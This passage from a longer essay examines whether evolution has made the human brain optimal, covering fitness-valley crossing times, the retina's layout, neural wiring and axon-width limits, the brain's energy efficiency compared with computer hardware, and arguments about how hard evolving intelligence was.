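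Bostrom and colleagues suggest the human appendix as an example of a feature that natural selection cannot easily remove. Appendicitis was often fatal before surgery and antibiotics, so people with no appendix might have been better off. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one, so shrinking it gradually would have increased the risk of infection before eliminating it.

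The sickle-cell gene is another case where selection cannot reach the best outcome. One copy of the sickle-cell variant gives resistance to malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, everyone would ideally have exactly one copy. Selection cannot produce this because a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies.

### How long it takes to cross a valley

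Suppose that two genes can each undergo one particular change. Fitness is 1.00 with neither change, 0.98 with either alone and 1.05 with both. The population has *N* = 10,000 breeding individuals, and each copy of a gene undergoes its change with probability *u* = 10⁻⁸ per generation. A single change costs *d* = 0.02, and the pair brings an advantage of *s* = 0.05. The rate of crossing is the product of three quantities:

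1. Each individual has two copies of both genes, which makes 40,000 copies in all. New single changes therefore appear at a rate of 4*Nu* = 0.0004 per generation, or one every 2,500 generations.
2. A copy with a single change leaves on average 0.98 copies in the next generation, 0.98² in the one after that, and so on. The total is 1/*d* = 50 copies before the line dies out. Each of them has a chance *u* of acquiring the other change, so the line produces the pair with probability *u*/*d*, or one in two million.
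3. Even a helpful combination usually disappears by accident while it is rare. It survives with probability of about 2*s*, or 10 percent.

Multiplying the three gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one crossing in 50 billion generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 90 times the age of the universe.

The formula agrees with the one in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2014) for organisms that reproduce without sex. For *N* organisms with one copy of each gene and one possible first step, the paper's rate is *Nu* × 2*us*/*d*. Doubling it for the second copy, and again because either change can come first, gives the rate above. The paper's approximation requires *d* to be much greater than 2√(*us*), which is about 0.00004 in this example, so the condition holds easily.

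Huge populations cross such valleys quickly. Among a trillion asexual microbes with one copy of each gene and the same values of *u*, *d* and *s*, about a million would carry one of the single changes at any moment. One of them would acquire the other change every 100 generations or so, and one such pair in ten would survive, so the population would cross the valley about once every 1,000 generations. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) found in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* that large populations may cross a valley even when a direct uphill path is available.

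Very small populations can cross in a different way, because a slightly harmful change can spread to everyone by chance. The population then needs only the second change. By Ochs and Desai's formulas, a population with 100 copies of each gene would cross about once in 900 million generations, which is still very slow but more than 50 times as fast as the population of 10,000 individuals. Medium-sized populations are the most likely to evolve whatever immediate improvement is available, even if it leads to a dead end.

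Sexual reproduction shuffles genes. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) reports that a little shuffling can speed up crossing by bringing together changes that arose in different individuals, but frequent shuffling can make crossing practically impossible. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, someone with one copy of each change passes both to only a quarter of their children. Because the combination keeps breaking up, it can spread only if the single changes first become common, even though each is harmful on its own. The expected wait then grows exponentially with population size, roughly as *e* to the power *Nd*²/*s*. In the example, *Nd*²/*s* is 80, and *e*⁸⁰ has 35 digits.

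Weissman and colleagues leave out numerical factors, so the exact number means little. But the estimate of 50 billion generations clearly applies only to genes so close together that shuffling separates them in well under 5 percent of generations. For most pairs of human genes the wait would be far longer, and a larger human population would lengthen it further.

A population can wait a long time for two mutations even when there is no valley to cross. Certain proteins switch genes on and off by attaching to short stretches of DNA. Using the same population size and mutation rate, Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, calculated how long a population would wait for one mutation that damages an attachment site and another that creates a new site nearby. The wait was more than 100 million years for humans but only a few million for fruit flies, which have much larger populations.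 Their basic formula treats the first mutation as harmless, and a harmful one would lengthen the wait.

How long evolution takes to produce a new feature depends heavily on whether partial success brings any benefit. Durrett and Schmidt estimated how long a particular eight-letter protein-binding site would take to appear in a 1,000-letter stretch of human DNA. If the protein needs all eight letters and the stretch contains no seven-letter match to start with, the average wait is 650 million years. If seven correct letters are enough, it is about 60,000 years.

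Critics of evolution have relied on cases where evolution is slow because partial progress brings no benefit. *A model shows that adaptation can be difficult without natural selection* (2021), a post on The Panda's Thumb, discusses a model by three affiliates of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. In the model, a population has to find exact DNA sequences and gains nothing from partial matches, and the wait is longer than the life of the universe. The post argues that partial matches do bring benefits in real organisms, so selection can build the sequences gradually.

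The long waits also apply only to a pair of changes chosen in advance. If a million different pairs would each bring the same advantage in the two-gene example, the population would cross one of the valleys every 50,000 generations. So the calculation shows that a particular improvement can be out of reach for a species like ours, even if it needs only two changes, but not that evolution fails to find improvements.

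### Peaks that selection has not reached

Even a mutation that helps by itself can take a long time to spread. If each copy raises fitness by a fraction *s*, the odds that a randomly chosen copy of the gene carries the mutation grow by a factor of about 1 + *s* per generation. The time to get from one frequency to another is therefore

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln(final odds ÷ initial odds).

A mutation with an advantage of 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to rise in frequency from 0.01 percent to 50 percent. The odds go from 1:9,999 to even, and the number of generations is the natural logarithm of 9,999, which is 9.21, divided by the advantage. This assumes that the mutation survives its first generations, and a single new copy with this advantage has only about one chance in 500 of doing so.

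Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure of 9,200 generations but call the mutation recessive, which means it helps only people with two copies. The figure fits a mutation that helps with each copy inherited. A recessive mutation at a frequency of 0.01 percent would help only one person in 100 million, so selection would hardly affect it. Its frequency *p* would increase by about *sp*²(1 − *p*) per generation, so the same rise would take about ten million generations, or 250 million years.

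The slow spread of beneficial mutations matters most when conditions change. People began to farm roughly 10,000 years ago, or 400 generations. A mutation would need an advantage of about 2.3 percent per copy to make the same rise in frequency in that time. Some mutations have had about that much advantage. Selection has favoured the ability to digest milk as an adult over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, yet only about 35 percent of the world's adults have it. Bostrom and colleagues add that selection can put only a few bits of information into the genome per generation, so it cannot quickly adapt many genes at once.

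The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev proved in 2019 that on some landscapes a population would take an infeasibly long time to reach the nearest peak, even if conditions stayed the same. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares such a landscape to a mountain turned into a maze. Each mutation that spreads can change which other mutations are helpful, so a population may have to gain, lose and regain the same mutation many times, even though every step increases fitness.

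Long routes of this kind are possible because there are so many genotypes. With 120 genes in two versions each, there are about 10³⁶ combinations. Srivastava and colleagues describe one of Kaznatcheev's landscapes with 120 genes and a single peak. Even if a new mutation spread through the whole population every second, reaching the peak would take longer than the time since the Big Bang.

Kaznatcheev had already published related results in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013). On some landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. On others, every point has a path to the single peak with fewer steps than there are genes, but a population that takes whichever helpful mutation happens to spread first will probably follow a vastly longer one. The paper also covers landscapes where each gene's effect depends on two others.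 If certain search problems have no fast solution, as computer scientists generally assume, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on every such landscape.

These results are about worst cases. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) notes that less strict measures might identify more landscapes where populations can find peaks efficiently, and that treating fitness as a single number is an idealisation. Nobody knows whether hard landscapes are common in nature, or even exist there, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real evolution from such simple models. But Kaznatcheev's proof does mean we can't infer that a species is at a local optimum just because it has had plenty of time to get there. If human brains are still below the nearest peak, some improvements would need only one change.

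### What fitness leaves out

Even a population at the highest fitness peak would have only the fittest brains, not necessarily the most capable ones. A larger brain needs more energy, especially in infancy. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the brain accounts for about 60 percent of a newborn's energy use, so its growth puts mother and child in competition for food. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head before caesarean sections became safe. A variant that made adults better at reasoning could therefore have died out because it made birth more dangerous. Saving energy also explains why bats that hunt in open spaces, where flying requires less information processing, have relatively small brains.

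Selection can also favour traits that don't benefit the species as a whole. Peacocks would probably be more numerous if they all had short tails, but a male with a short tail would not find a mate while the others had long ones. Some human talents may have a similar origin. Bostrom and colleagues think musical and artistic ability probably helped our ancestors attract mates, in which case selection would have improved these abilities beyond what survival required.

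Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, point out that selection does not always maximise fitness in the sense of the number of an individual's own surviving offspring. A gene can spread because it leads its carriers to help relatives who have the same gene. It can also spread by getting into more than its fair share of sperm or eggs, even if it doesn't benefit the carrier.

Good decisions help survival, but this does not guarantee that natural selection has led us to make the best ones. Several theories in cognitive science hold that evolution gave people ready-made shortcuts, which spare them from having to work out the best action each time. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three such theories and shows that no method can reliably find the right shortcuts in a reasonable time. The theories therefore move the difficulty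 from the individual's lifetime to evolution without removing it. Selection for general problem-solving ability avoids this difficulty, but leaves the individual to solve the hard problems.

### The dispute over optimality

Biologists have long argued about how far to assume that organisms are well designed. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues for treating each feature of an organism as the best solution to some problem. The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangular spaces below the domes of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Resting a dome on round arches always creates such spaces, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the mosaics.

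Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are by-products of this kind, and that others result from chance or from the way embryos grow. They complained that when one story about a feature's usefulness failed, biologists made up another. The ability to read is a good candidate for a by-product, since writing is only about 5,000 years old. The account of the appendix given above is plausible, but no one has shown that our ancestors would have left more children without one.

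John Maynard Smith had answered similar criticisms in 1978, and defended optimality models again with Geoffrey Parker in 1990. To build such a model, a biologist lists the options open to an animal, the constraints on it and a measure of success, and calculates the best option. Parker did this for dung flies. A male that mates for longer fertilises more eggs but has less time to find other females. The model predicted that matings would last about 41 minutes, and real ones last about 36. Maynard Smith and Parker said that a comparison like this tests whether the biologist has identified the right options, constraints and measure of success. It does not test whether animals are optimal, because the model assumes that they are.

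This is a good defence of the method, but it also limits what we can conclude about step 4 from a successful model. "Optimal" in such a model means the best of the listed options under the listed constraints, and an engineer may have other options. Evidence that nervous systems use close to the shortest possible wiring is limited in the same way, because it concerns one quantity and takes much of the layout as given. Gould and Lewontin's criticism removes a reason to think that the brain is optimal, but it does not identify anything in the brain that could be better, so it does not establish step 4.

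### The retina

The retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye, is the best-known candidate for a flaw in the nervous system. In vertebrates, light passes through layers of neurons before it reaches the rods and cones that detect it. The fibres to the brain start on the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which gives each eye a blind spot. An octopus has its light detectors at the front and its fibres behind them, so it has no blind spot.

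The vertebrate retina develops from an outgrowth of the embryo's brain that folds in on itself, which leaves the detectors facing away from the light. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that an engineer would laugh at this arrangement, though he conceded that it probably does little harm to the image. It looks like a local optimum, because turning the detectors round would require many changes to the embryo's development, and an eye with only some of those changes might not work at all.

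Later research has made the charge of bad design less convincing. In 2007 Franze and colleagues studied Müller cells, long supporting cells that run through the retina from front to back. When they placed a single Müller cell between two optical fibres, more light passed from one fibre to the other. They concluded that the cells carry light through the layers of neurons to the detectors with little scattering. The layers therefore interfere with vision less than one would expect, but this does not show that an eye is better off with them in front, because light would not need to be guided through them if they were behind the detectors.

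Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, argue that the arrangement has the advantage of saving space. An eye needs some distance between the lens and the detectors to form a sharp image, and vertebrates use part of that space for neurons that process the image. If the detectors were in front, those neurons would have to go behind them, making the eye larger, or somewhere else, as in octopuses, which do much of this processing in the brain. Saving space is valuable to a newly hatched fish, whose eyes are tiny, but matters little in an eye as large as ours.

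So the retina is weaker evidence for step 4 than it first appears. The blind spot is a real but small defect, since each eye sees what falls in the other's blind spot. Whether the whole layout is a mistake depends on the size of the eye and on where else the neurons could go. Most early phone cameras had a similar problem, with metal wiring in front of the light-detecting layer, because such sensors were easier to manufacture. Manufacturers later moved the wiring behind the detectors so that the sensors caught more light, and they could do this without a series of working intermediate designs.

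## How close the brain comes to physical limits

The layout of the retina may suit a tiny eye that grows from living cells, but manufacturers of phone cameras can use other materials. A similar distinction applies to every physical property of the brain. No engineer could get past a physical limit, because it holds for any device, but a tissue limit holds only for things made of cells. A neuron can be about as fast as any cell can be and still carry signals far more slowly than a copper wire.

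### Rods and single photons

Light comes in indivisible units called photons, so no detector can respond to less than one. The rods in the human eye reach this limit. In 1942 Selig Hecht and two colleagues showed faint flashes to people whose eyes had adapted to the dark. They could see a flash when 54 to 148 photons reached the eye, and the team estimated that the rods absorbed 5 to 14 of them. The flash covered about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any two hit the same rod is about 4 percent, so one photon must be enough to make a rod respond. Later recordings from single rods confirmed this.

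Engineers cannot build a detector that responds to less light than a rod does, but rods fall well short of physical limits in the share of photons they detect and in how fast they respond. About a tenth of the photons in Hecht's flashes triggered a rod, whereas the best superconducting detectors, which work only near absolute zero, register more than nine-tenths. A rod takes about a fifth of a second to reach its peak response, while a silicon detector can respond within a billionth of a second.

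### How much wiring a worm needs

Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so biologists have asked whether nervous systems connect their neurons with as little fibre as possible. An early study found that the roundworm's 11 ganglia, which are clusters of neurons, lie along its body in the order that needs the least fibre, out of about 40 million possible orders.

Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, asked the same question about individual neurons. They kept all the worm's connections and calculated where 279 neurons would lie if its wiring used as few resources as possible. Most of the neurons were close to their calculated positions, but some were far away. The team suggested that these exceptions were related to how fibres reach their targets as the worm grows and to the special role of some neurons that command movement.

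Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, found much more room for improvement. Their program repeatedly swapped the positions of three neurons and measured the total wiring length. Early in the search it accepted some swaps that lengthened the wiring, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. The best layout it found for 277 of the worm's neurons needed 48 percent less wiring than the real one. For 95 areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, the reduction was 32 percent, or 12.5 percent if only areas of about the same size could trade places.

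Both results can be right because the two teams minimised different things. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* explains that Chen and colleagues matched the real worm most closely by minimising squared distances along its body. Kaiser and Hilgetag minimised ordinary distances in two dimensions and moved neurons only into positions that other neurons already occupied.

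Minimising total wiring and minimising the sum of squared distances can give different layouts. Suppose a neuron connects to two cells at one spot and to a third cell 10 units away. It needs the least wiring, 10 units, if it sits beside the pair. But the sum of the squared distances is smallest if it sits a third of the way towards the third cell, where it needs 13.3 units, a third more wiring than necessary. Squaring would make sense if long connections needed disproportionately more resources, perhaps because they need thicker fibres, but a good match to the worm's layout doesn't prove that they do.

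Kaiser and Hilgetag also asked what long connections are for. Moving neurons while keeping their connections cannot change how many neurons a signal passes through, so they instead left the neurons in place and connected them mainly to their neighbours. This cut the wiring by up to 90 percent, but signals then had to pass through more neurons on average. Every extra neuron adds delay, noise and another chance for the signal to fail. A single synapse may fail to release its chemicals 50 to 90 percent of the time.

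They concluded that nervous systems keep the number of steps in their paths low as well as saving wire. The evidence is weaker than it looks. On a scale from 0 for the shortest possible paths to 1 for the longest, the real networks scored close to 0, but randomly connected networks scored only 0.01 to 0.02. Nearly any network with some long connections will have short paths, so selection need not have fine-tuned them.

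They also tried every possible swap of two neurons in the worm, and 19 percent of the swaps shortened the wiring. In the macaque, 29 percent of swaps between two brain areas did. If total length were all that mattered and one mutation could swap two neurons, selection should have made these improvements long ago and left the wiring at a local optimum. More likely, other things matter too, or a swap that is easy for a computer program would require many changes to how an embryo grows.

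A later study partly reconciles the two pictures. In *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2007) found that 84 percent of the worm's neurons form a network that is close to optimal, with an average position error of 5.4 percent. They searched for the part of the network that fits best, so they were likely to find a good fit somewhere. But they also found that the connections to sense organs and muscles, only 15 percent of the total, are enough alone to predict the main groupings of neurons. They do not expect whole nervous systems to use the least possible wire.

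Whether a single synapse is optimal also depends on what is being optimized. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapses that pass signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Each incoming spike produces a current in the receiving neuron. A larger current would transmit more information but less per unit of energy, and the actual current is the size that transmits the most information per unit of energy. This may be best for an animal that has to find its own food, but an engineer with plentiful power might prefer the extra information.

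### Thin axons misfire

Thinner axons, the fibres that carry spikes, would let a brain fit more connections into the same space, but the way spikes work sets a minimum width. An axon's membrane contains sodium channels, which open when the voltage rises. The current that flows in through them raises the voltage further, which is how a spike spreads along the axon. Heat also makes channels open at random. One random opening makes little difference in a thick axon, but a thin axon has fewer channels and each one changes the voltage more, so a single opening can start a false spike.

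Faisal, White and Laughlin simulated this problem in 2005. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, quotes their result in its entry *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. Stray spikes become noticeable, at more than one every 50 seconds, in axons between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) reports that stray spikes increase exponentially as axons get thinner, and that communication breaks down at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres.

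Thin axons are unreliable even above that width. In Faisal and Laughlin's simulation of an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, about one stray spike appeared every second. The timing of genuine spikes also became less precise as they travelled, and the information each spike carried fell from about 3.5 bits to about 2.6 bits over two millimetres. These results come from simulations because it is very hard to record from such thin fibres, but the same effects appeared in models of squid and rodent axons, which have different channels and work at very different temperatures. The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres wide.

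In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Laughlin says that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. That is closer to the width at which the papers say misfiring begins than to the width at which they say communication breaks down. He also says that axons in the cortex are pretty close to the physical limit. The thinnest ones are, but the local branches of cortical axons average 0.3 micrometres, about three times the width at which signalling breaks down. Noise sets a minimum width for axons but doesn't by itself explain their average width.

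Cell bodies have a minimum size too. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that simulated compartments less than 5 micrometres wide fire more than 10 stray spikes per second. Very small compartments also seem to have no room for the mitochondria (which supply the cell's energy) needed to power so many spikes.

Thermal noise affects every device, but the minimum width of an axon is a limit of biological tissue, because it depends on the properties of ion channels. Laughlin explains that stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but a neuron would need more energy to control them. A cell can also reduce noise by having more channels, but this also uses energy. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) calculated the number of channels that would transmit the most information per unit of energy, and found that it depends on how reliable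 the incoming signal is and how much energy the cell needs to keep running. Metal wires have no channels that could open by accident, and the narrowest wires on current chips are less than 0.02 micrometres wide.

### Thick axons and large brains

Thicker axons carry spikes faster and more reliably, but they use more energy and space. Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its spikes only about 40 percent faster, because speed grows with the square root of width. To double the speed, an axon would have to be four times as wide, use four times as much energy, and take up 16 times as much space.

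This makes it hard to add more connections to a brain. Extra fibres push neurons further apart, so signals take longer to arrive unless the fibres also become thicker, which pushes the neurons still further apart. *Wiring Optimization in the Brain* calls the point at which this cycle continues indefinitely the "wiring catastrophe" and shows that it comes when wiring fills 60 percent of the tissue. Wiring here means both axons and dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals.

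The figure follows from a calculation. Suppose a piece of cortex becomes *L* times as long, wide and high, but signals must still cross it in the same time.

1. The signals have *L* times as far to go, so they must travel *L* times as fast.
2. Speed grows with the square root of width, so the fibres must be *L*² times as wide, which gives them *L*⁴ times the cross-section.
3. The fibres are also *L* times as long, so their volume grows by a factor of *L*⁵, while the volume of the whole piece grows by only *L*³.

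If the original piece has a volume of 1 and fibres fill a fraction *w* of it, the enlarged piece has *L*³ − *wL*⁵ left for everything else. This room is largest when *wL*², the share of the enlarged piece that the fibres fill, is 3/5. Once fibres fill more than 60 percent, making the cortex bigger leaves less room for synapses and cell bodies. Wiring already fills about 60 percent of the cortex's grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. Adding more wiring would mean longer delays, thinner fibres or giving up something else.

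Long-distance fibres run through the white matter beneath the grey matter. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites a comparison of 59 mammal species in which white matter volume grows as grey matter volume raised to the power 1.23. Doubling the grey matter therefore requires about 2.35 times as much white matter. White matter has less than 7 percent of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals, but nearly 80 percent in whales and elephants.

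Even with all this extra wiring, large brains are slower and less well connected. Signals take from a few milliseconds to more than 15 to travel between the two halves of a human brain. They take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Large brains cope by dividing into specialised areas with few direct connections between them. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* concludes that brains probably have to give up some computing power as they grow, to limit their size and energy use.

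### Whether greater intelligence is blocked

Scientific American uses these findings to argue that evolution could not make us much more intelligent. More neurons would need disproportionately more wiring and energy, and signals would take longer to cross the brain. Smaller neurons would pack together more closely but misfire more often, and faster axons would take up more space. The article concludes that physical limits would soon block these improvements. It adds that bees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals all seem to have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which may mean that evolution has found the best design.

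The trade-offs mean that further improvements take more resources, but they don't show that improvement has to stop. Laughlin doubts that brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light and expects diminishing returns. The similar circuits in different animals are also weak evidence of a limit. Evolution might have arrived at the same plan repeatedly because it is the easiest one to reach with neurons, even if a better one exists.

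Evolution has also overcome apparent limits before. In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain grows, and a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. In primates most neurons stay small, so ours weighs about 1.4 kilograms. Someone who had studied only rodents could easily have mistaken a limit on rodent brains for a limit on all brains. Werbos and Wack describe another way human brains may save energy. In nine of the ten mammal species studied, larger neurons have more ion channels in each patch of membrane, but human neurons have far fewer than this rule predicts and so should use less energy.

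These limits on neurons determine how many spikes a brain can send, how fast, and how much energy this takes, but they don't directly limit what a mind can achieve with those spikes. People can do better at a mental task by learning a better method. Werbos and Wack point out that IQ scores rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century, although our brains did not change biologically. Higher scores don't necessarily mean that people became that much more intelligent, but they do show that performance can improve a great deal without better neurons. The limits set by ion channels also wouldn't apply to a mind made of something other than neurons.

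### The energy cost of a bit

Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Neurons use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. In 1998 Laughlin and two colleagues used measurements from cells in the blowfly's retina to estimate how many molecules of ATP, the chemical that cells use as fuel, it takes to transmit one bit of information. They estimated about 10,000 molecules at a chemical synapse, and between 1 million and 10 million when a cell transmits the bit as spikes or as a smoothly varying voltage. A molecule of ATP supplies about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so a bit takes about 270,000 times the minimum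 energy at a synapse, and between 27 million and 270 million times the minimum as spikes or a varying voltage.

The energy needed to transmit a bit also depends on how active the cell is. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* reports that light-detecting cells in four species of fly have a fixed energy use of about 20 percent of their maximum, even in the dark. In brighter light they transmit more bits, so they use less energy per bit.

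The human brain also needs a lot of energy just to keep running. It makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). That is roughly 20 watts. Jamadar (2025) estimates that concentrating on a task adds only about 5 percent, or 1 watt. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that an average synapse in a primate's cortex uses between 160,000 and 280,000 molecules of ATP per second. That would be enough energy to erase between 4 million and 8 million bits per second if each erasure used the thermodynamic minimum.

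Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy a neuron uses for computation, or combining its inputs, from the energy it uses to send the result to other neurons. An earlier version of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. Other researchers might draw the line between the two elsewhere. But even on this narrow definition of computation, Levy and Calvert found that a neuron gets about 100 million times fewer bits per joule than the physical ideal.

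They also calculated how many synaptic transmissions a neuron should need before it fires to get the most information per unit of energy. The best number is about 2,000, close to their estimate from measurements of real neurons. So a neuron may be nearly as energy-efficient as it can be, given the energy it needs to run and to send signals, even though it uses 100 million times the theoretical minimum.

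However, no useful device could run at that minimum. It applies only to a process that takes unlimited time, and a bit protected by so little energy would be very unreliable. If heat flips a bit with a probability of about *e* to the power −*E*/*kT*, where *E* is the energy barrier that protects it, an error rate of one in a million needs a barrier about 20 times *kT* ln 2. A signal that has to travel also needs enough energy to stand out from the noise when it arrives.

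Jake Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* takes such requirements into account and concludes instead that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a computer of its size. Cannell assumes that a signal must lose a minimum amount of energy for roughly every nanometre of wire it travels. On that assumption, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt, which is not far below what it uses. But the assumption describes ordinary wires and axons. Cannell accepts that light would carry signals over long distances with far less energy and that superconducting wires avoid the loss, but considers both impractical for most of the short connections in a computer. So even if the estimate is right, it is a limit for familiar kinds of wiring, not a general physical limit.

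### Brains and computers

Cannell also compares the brain with computer hardware. The table uses the essay's figures for speed and synaptic precision, and more recent figures for computers.

| Property | Human brain | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | About 100 metres per second | About 150 million metres per second |
| Fastest switching | About 1,000 times per second | About 1 billion times per second |
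| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 1,400 watts for one leading AI processor of 2025 |
| Precision of a stored value | About 5 bits per synapse | Usually 4 to 16 bits in AI systems |
| Copying what it has learned | Only by teaching | Exact |

The first two rows give computers an advantage of about a million, but that doesn't mean an artificial brain could think a million times as fast on the same power. If each operation uses the same energy, a machine that performs 1,000 times as many per second needs 1,000 times as much power. Cannell estimates that an electronic equivalent of the brain could run on about 10 watts at the brain's speed, but would need about 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times as fast. A data centre can easily supply that much power, though a skull could not get rid of the heat. Slowness may be a sensible way for a brain to run on little energy, but engineers can give a machine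 more.

Computers can store a number without drift and copy it perfectly, and this difference from the brain matters more than precision. Five bits can distinguish 32 strengths, and AI systems often work well with numbers of only 4 or 8 bits.

Brains still use less energy than chips to move information. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that a chip uses about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) to add two 32-bit numbers, but about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per bit fetched, 25 to 250 times what a blowfly's neuron uses to transmit a bit as spikes. The comparison is rough because the fly's figure is per bit of information that gets through, while the chip's is per stored digit.

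The difference becomes very large for a network the size of a brain. Cannell calculates that reading 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from a processor's separate memory would take almost 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids this because each synapse stores its strength where it uses it. Operators of AI systems reduce the energy used per request by handling many users' requests each time they read the connection strengths, but this doesn't help a machine that has to think about one thing at a time.

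Whether a brain or a computer uses less energy for a whole task depends on the task. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A 20-watt brain uses that much in about 43 seconds. If a person would need longer than that to write an equally good answer, the computer uses less energy. But long chains of reasoning can use far more energy than a typical request, and Google's figure leaves out the energy used in training.

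The brain's advantage is largest in training. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training the language model Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours. A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, nearly 90,000 times less. But a developer can copy a trained model exactly, any number of times, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If more than 90,000 people use the model, its training takes less energy per user than one brain uses in 20 years.

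## Whether engineers can improve on what evolution built

Fast chips and exact copying are of little use to engineers who don't know what program to run. Yet evolution produced brains that think without any knowledge of how thinking works. Chalmers builds an argument on this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people will be able to produce AI before long.
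3. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

The terms mean the same as in Chalmers's argument for copying brains. The argument for the second premise is that evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan, should get the same result much faster. Chalmers mentions several objections, including that evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is the more serious worry, because our own existence may be no evidence of how much of it evolution needed.

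### Observers and luck

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two hypotheses. On the first, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. On the second, there is no such path, and intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. On either hypothesis, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

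Whether our existence still favours one hypothesis depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this and find that your room is one of the first ten. The unsettled question is how likely you should then think heads is.

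Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 percent chance of being there if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

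Self-sampling gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis about evolution, since all observers find that they evolved. Self-indication favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any contrary biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to settling a biological question with so little biological evidence. Self-indication also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided that this had a nonzero prior probability. Anyone who wants the biological evidence to matter therefore has to assess the history of life under self-sampling.

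### Octopuses and the age of the Earth

The selection effect guarantees that every step on our own line of descent happened at least once, but not that anything similar happened on other lines. Clever animals distantly related to us are therefore useful evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, which separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

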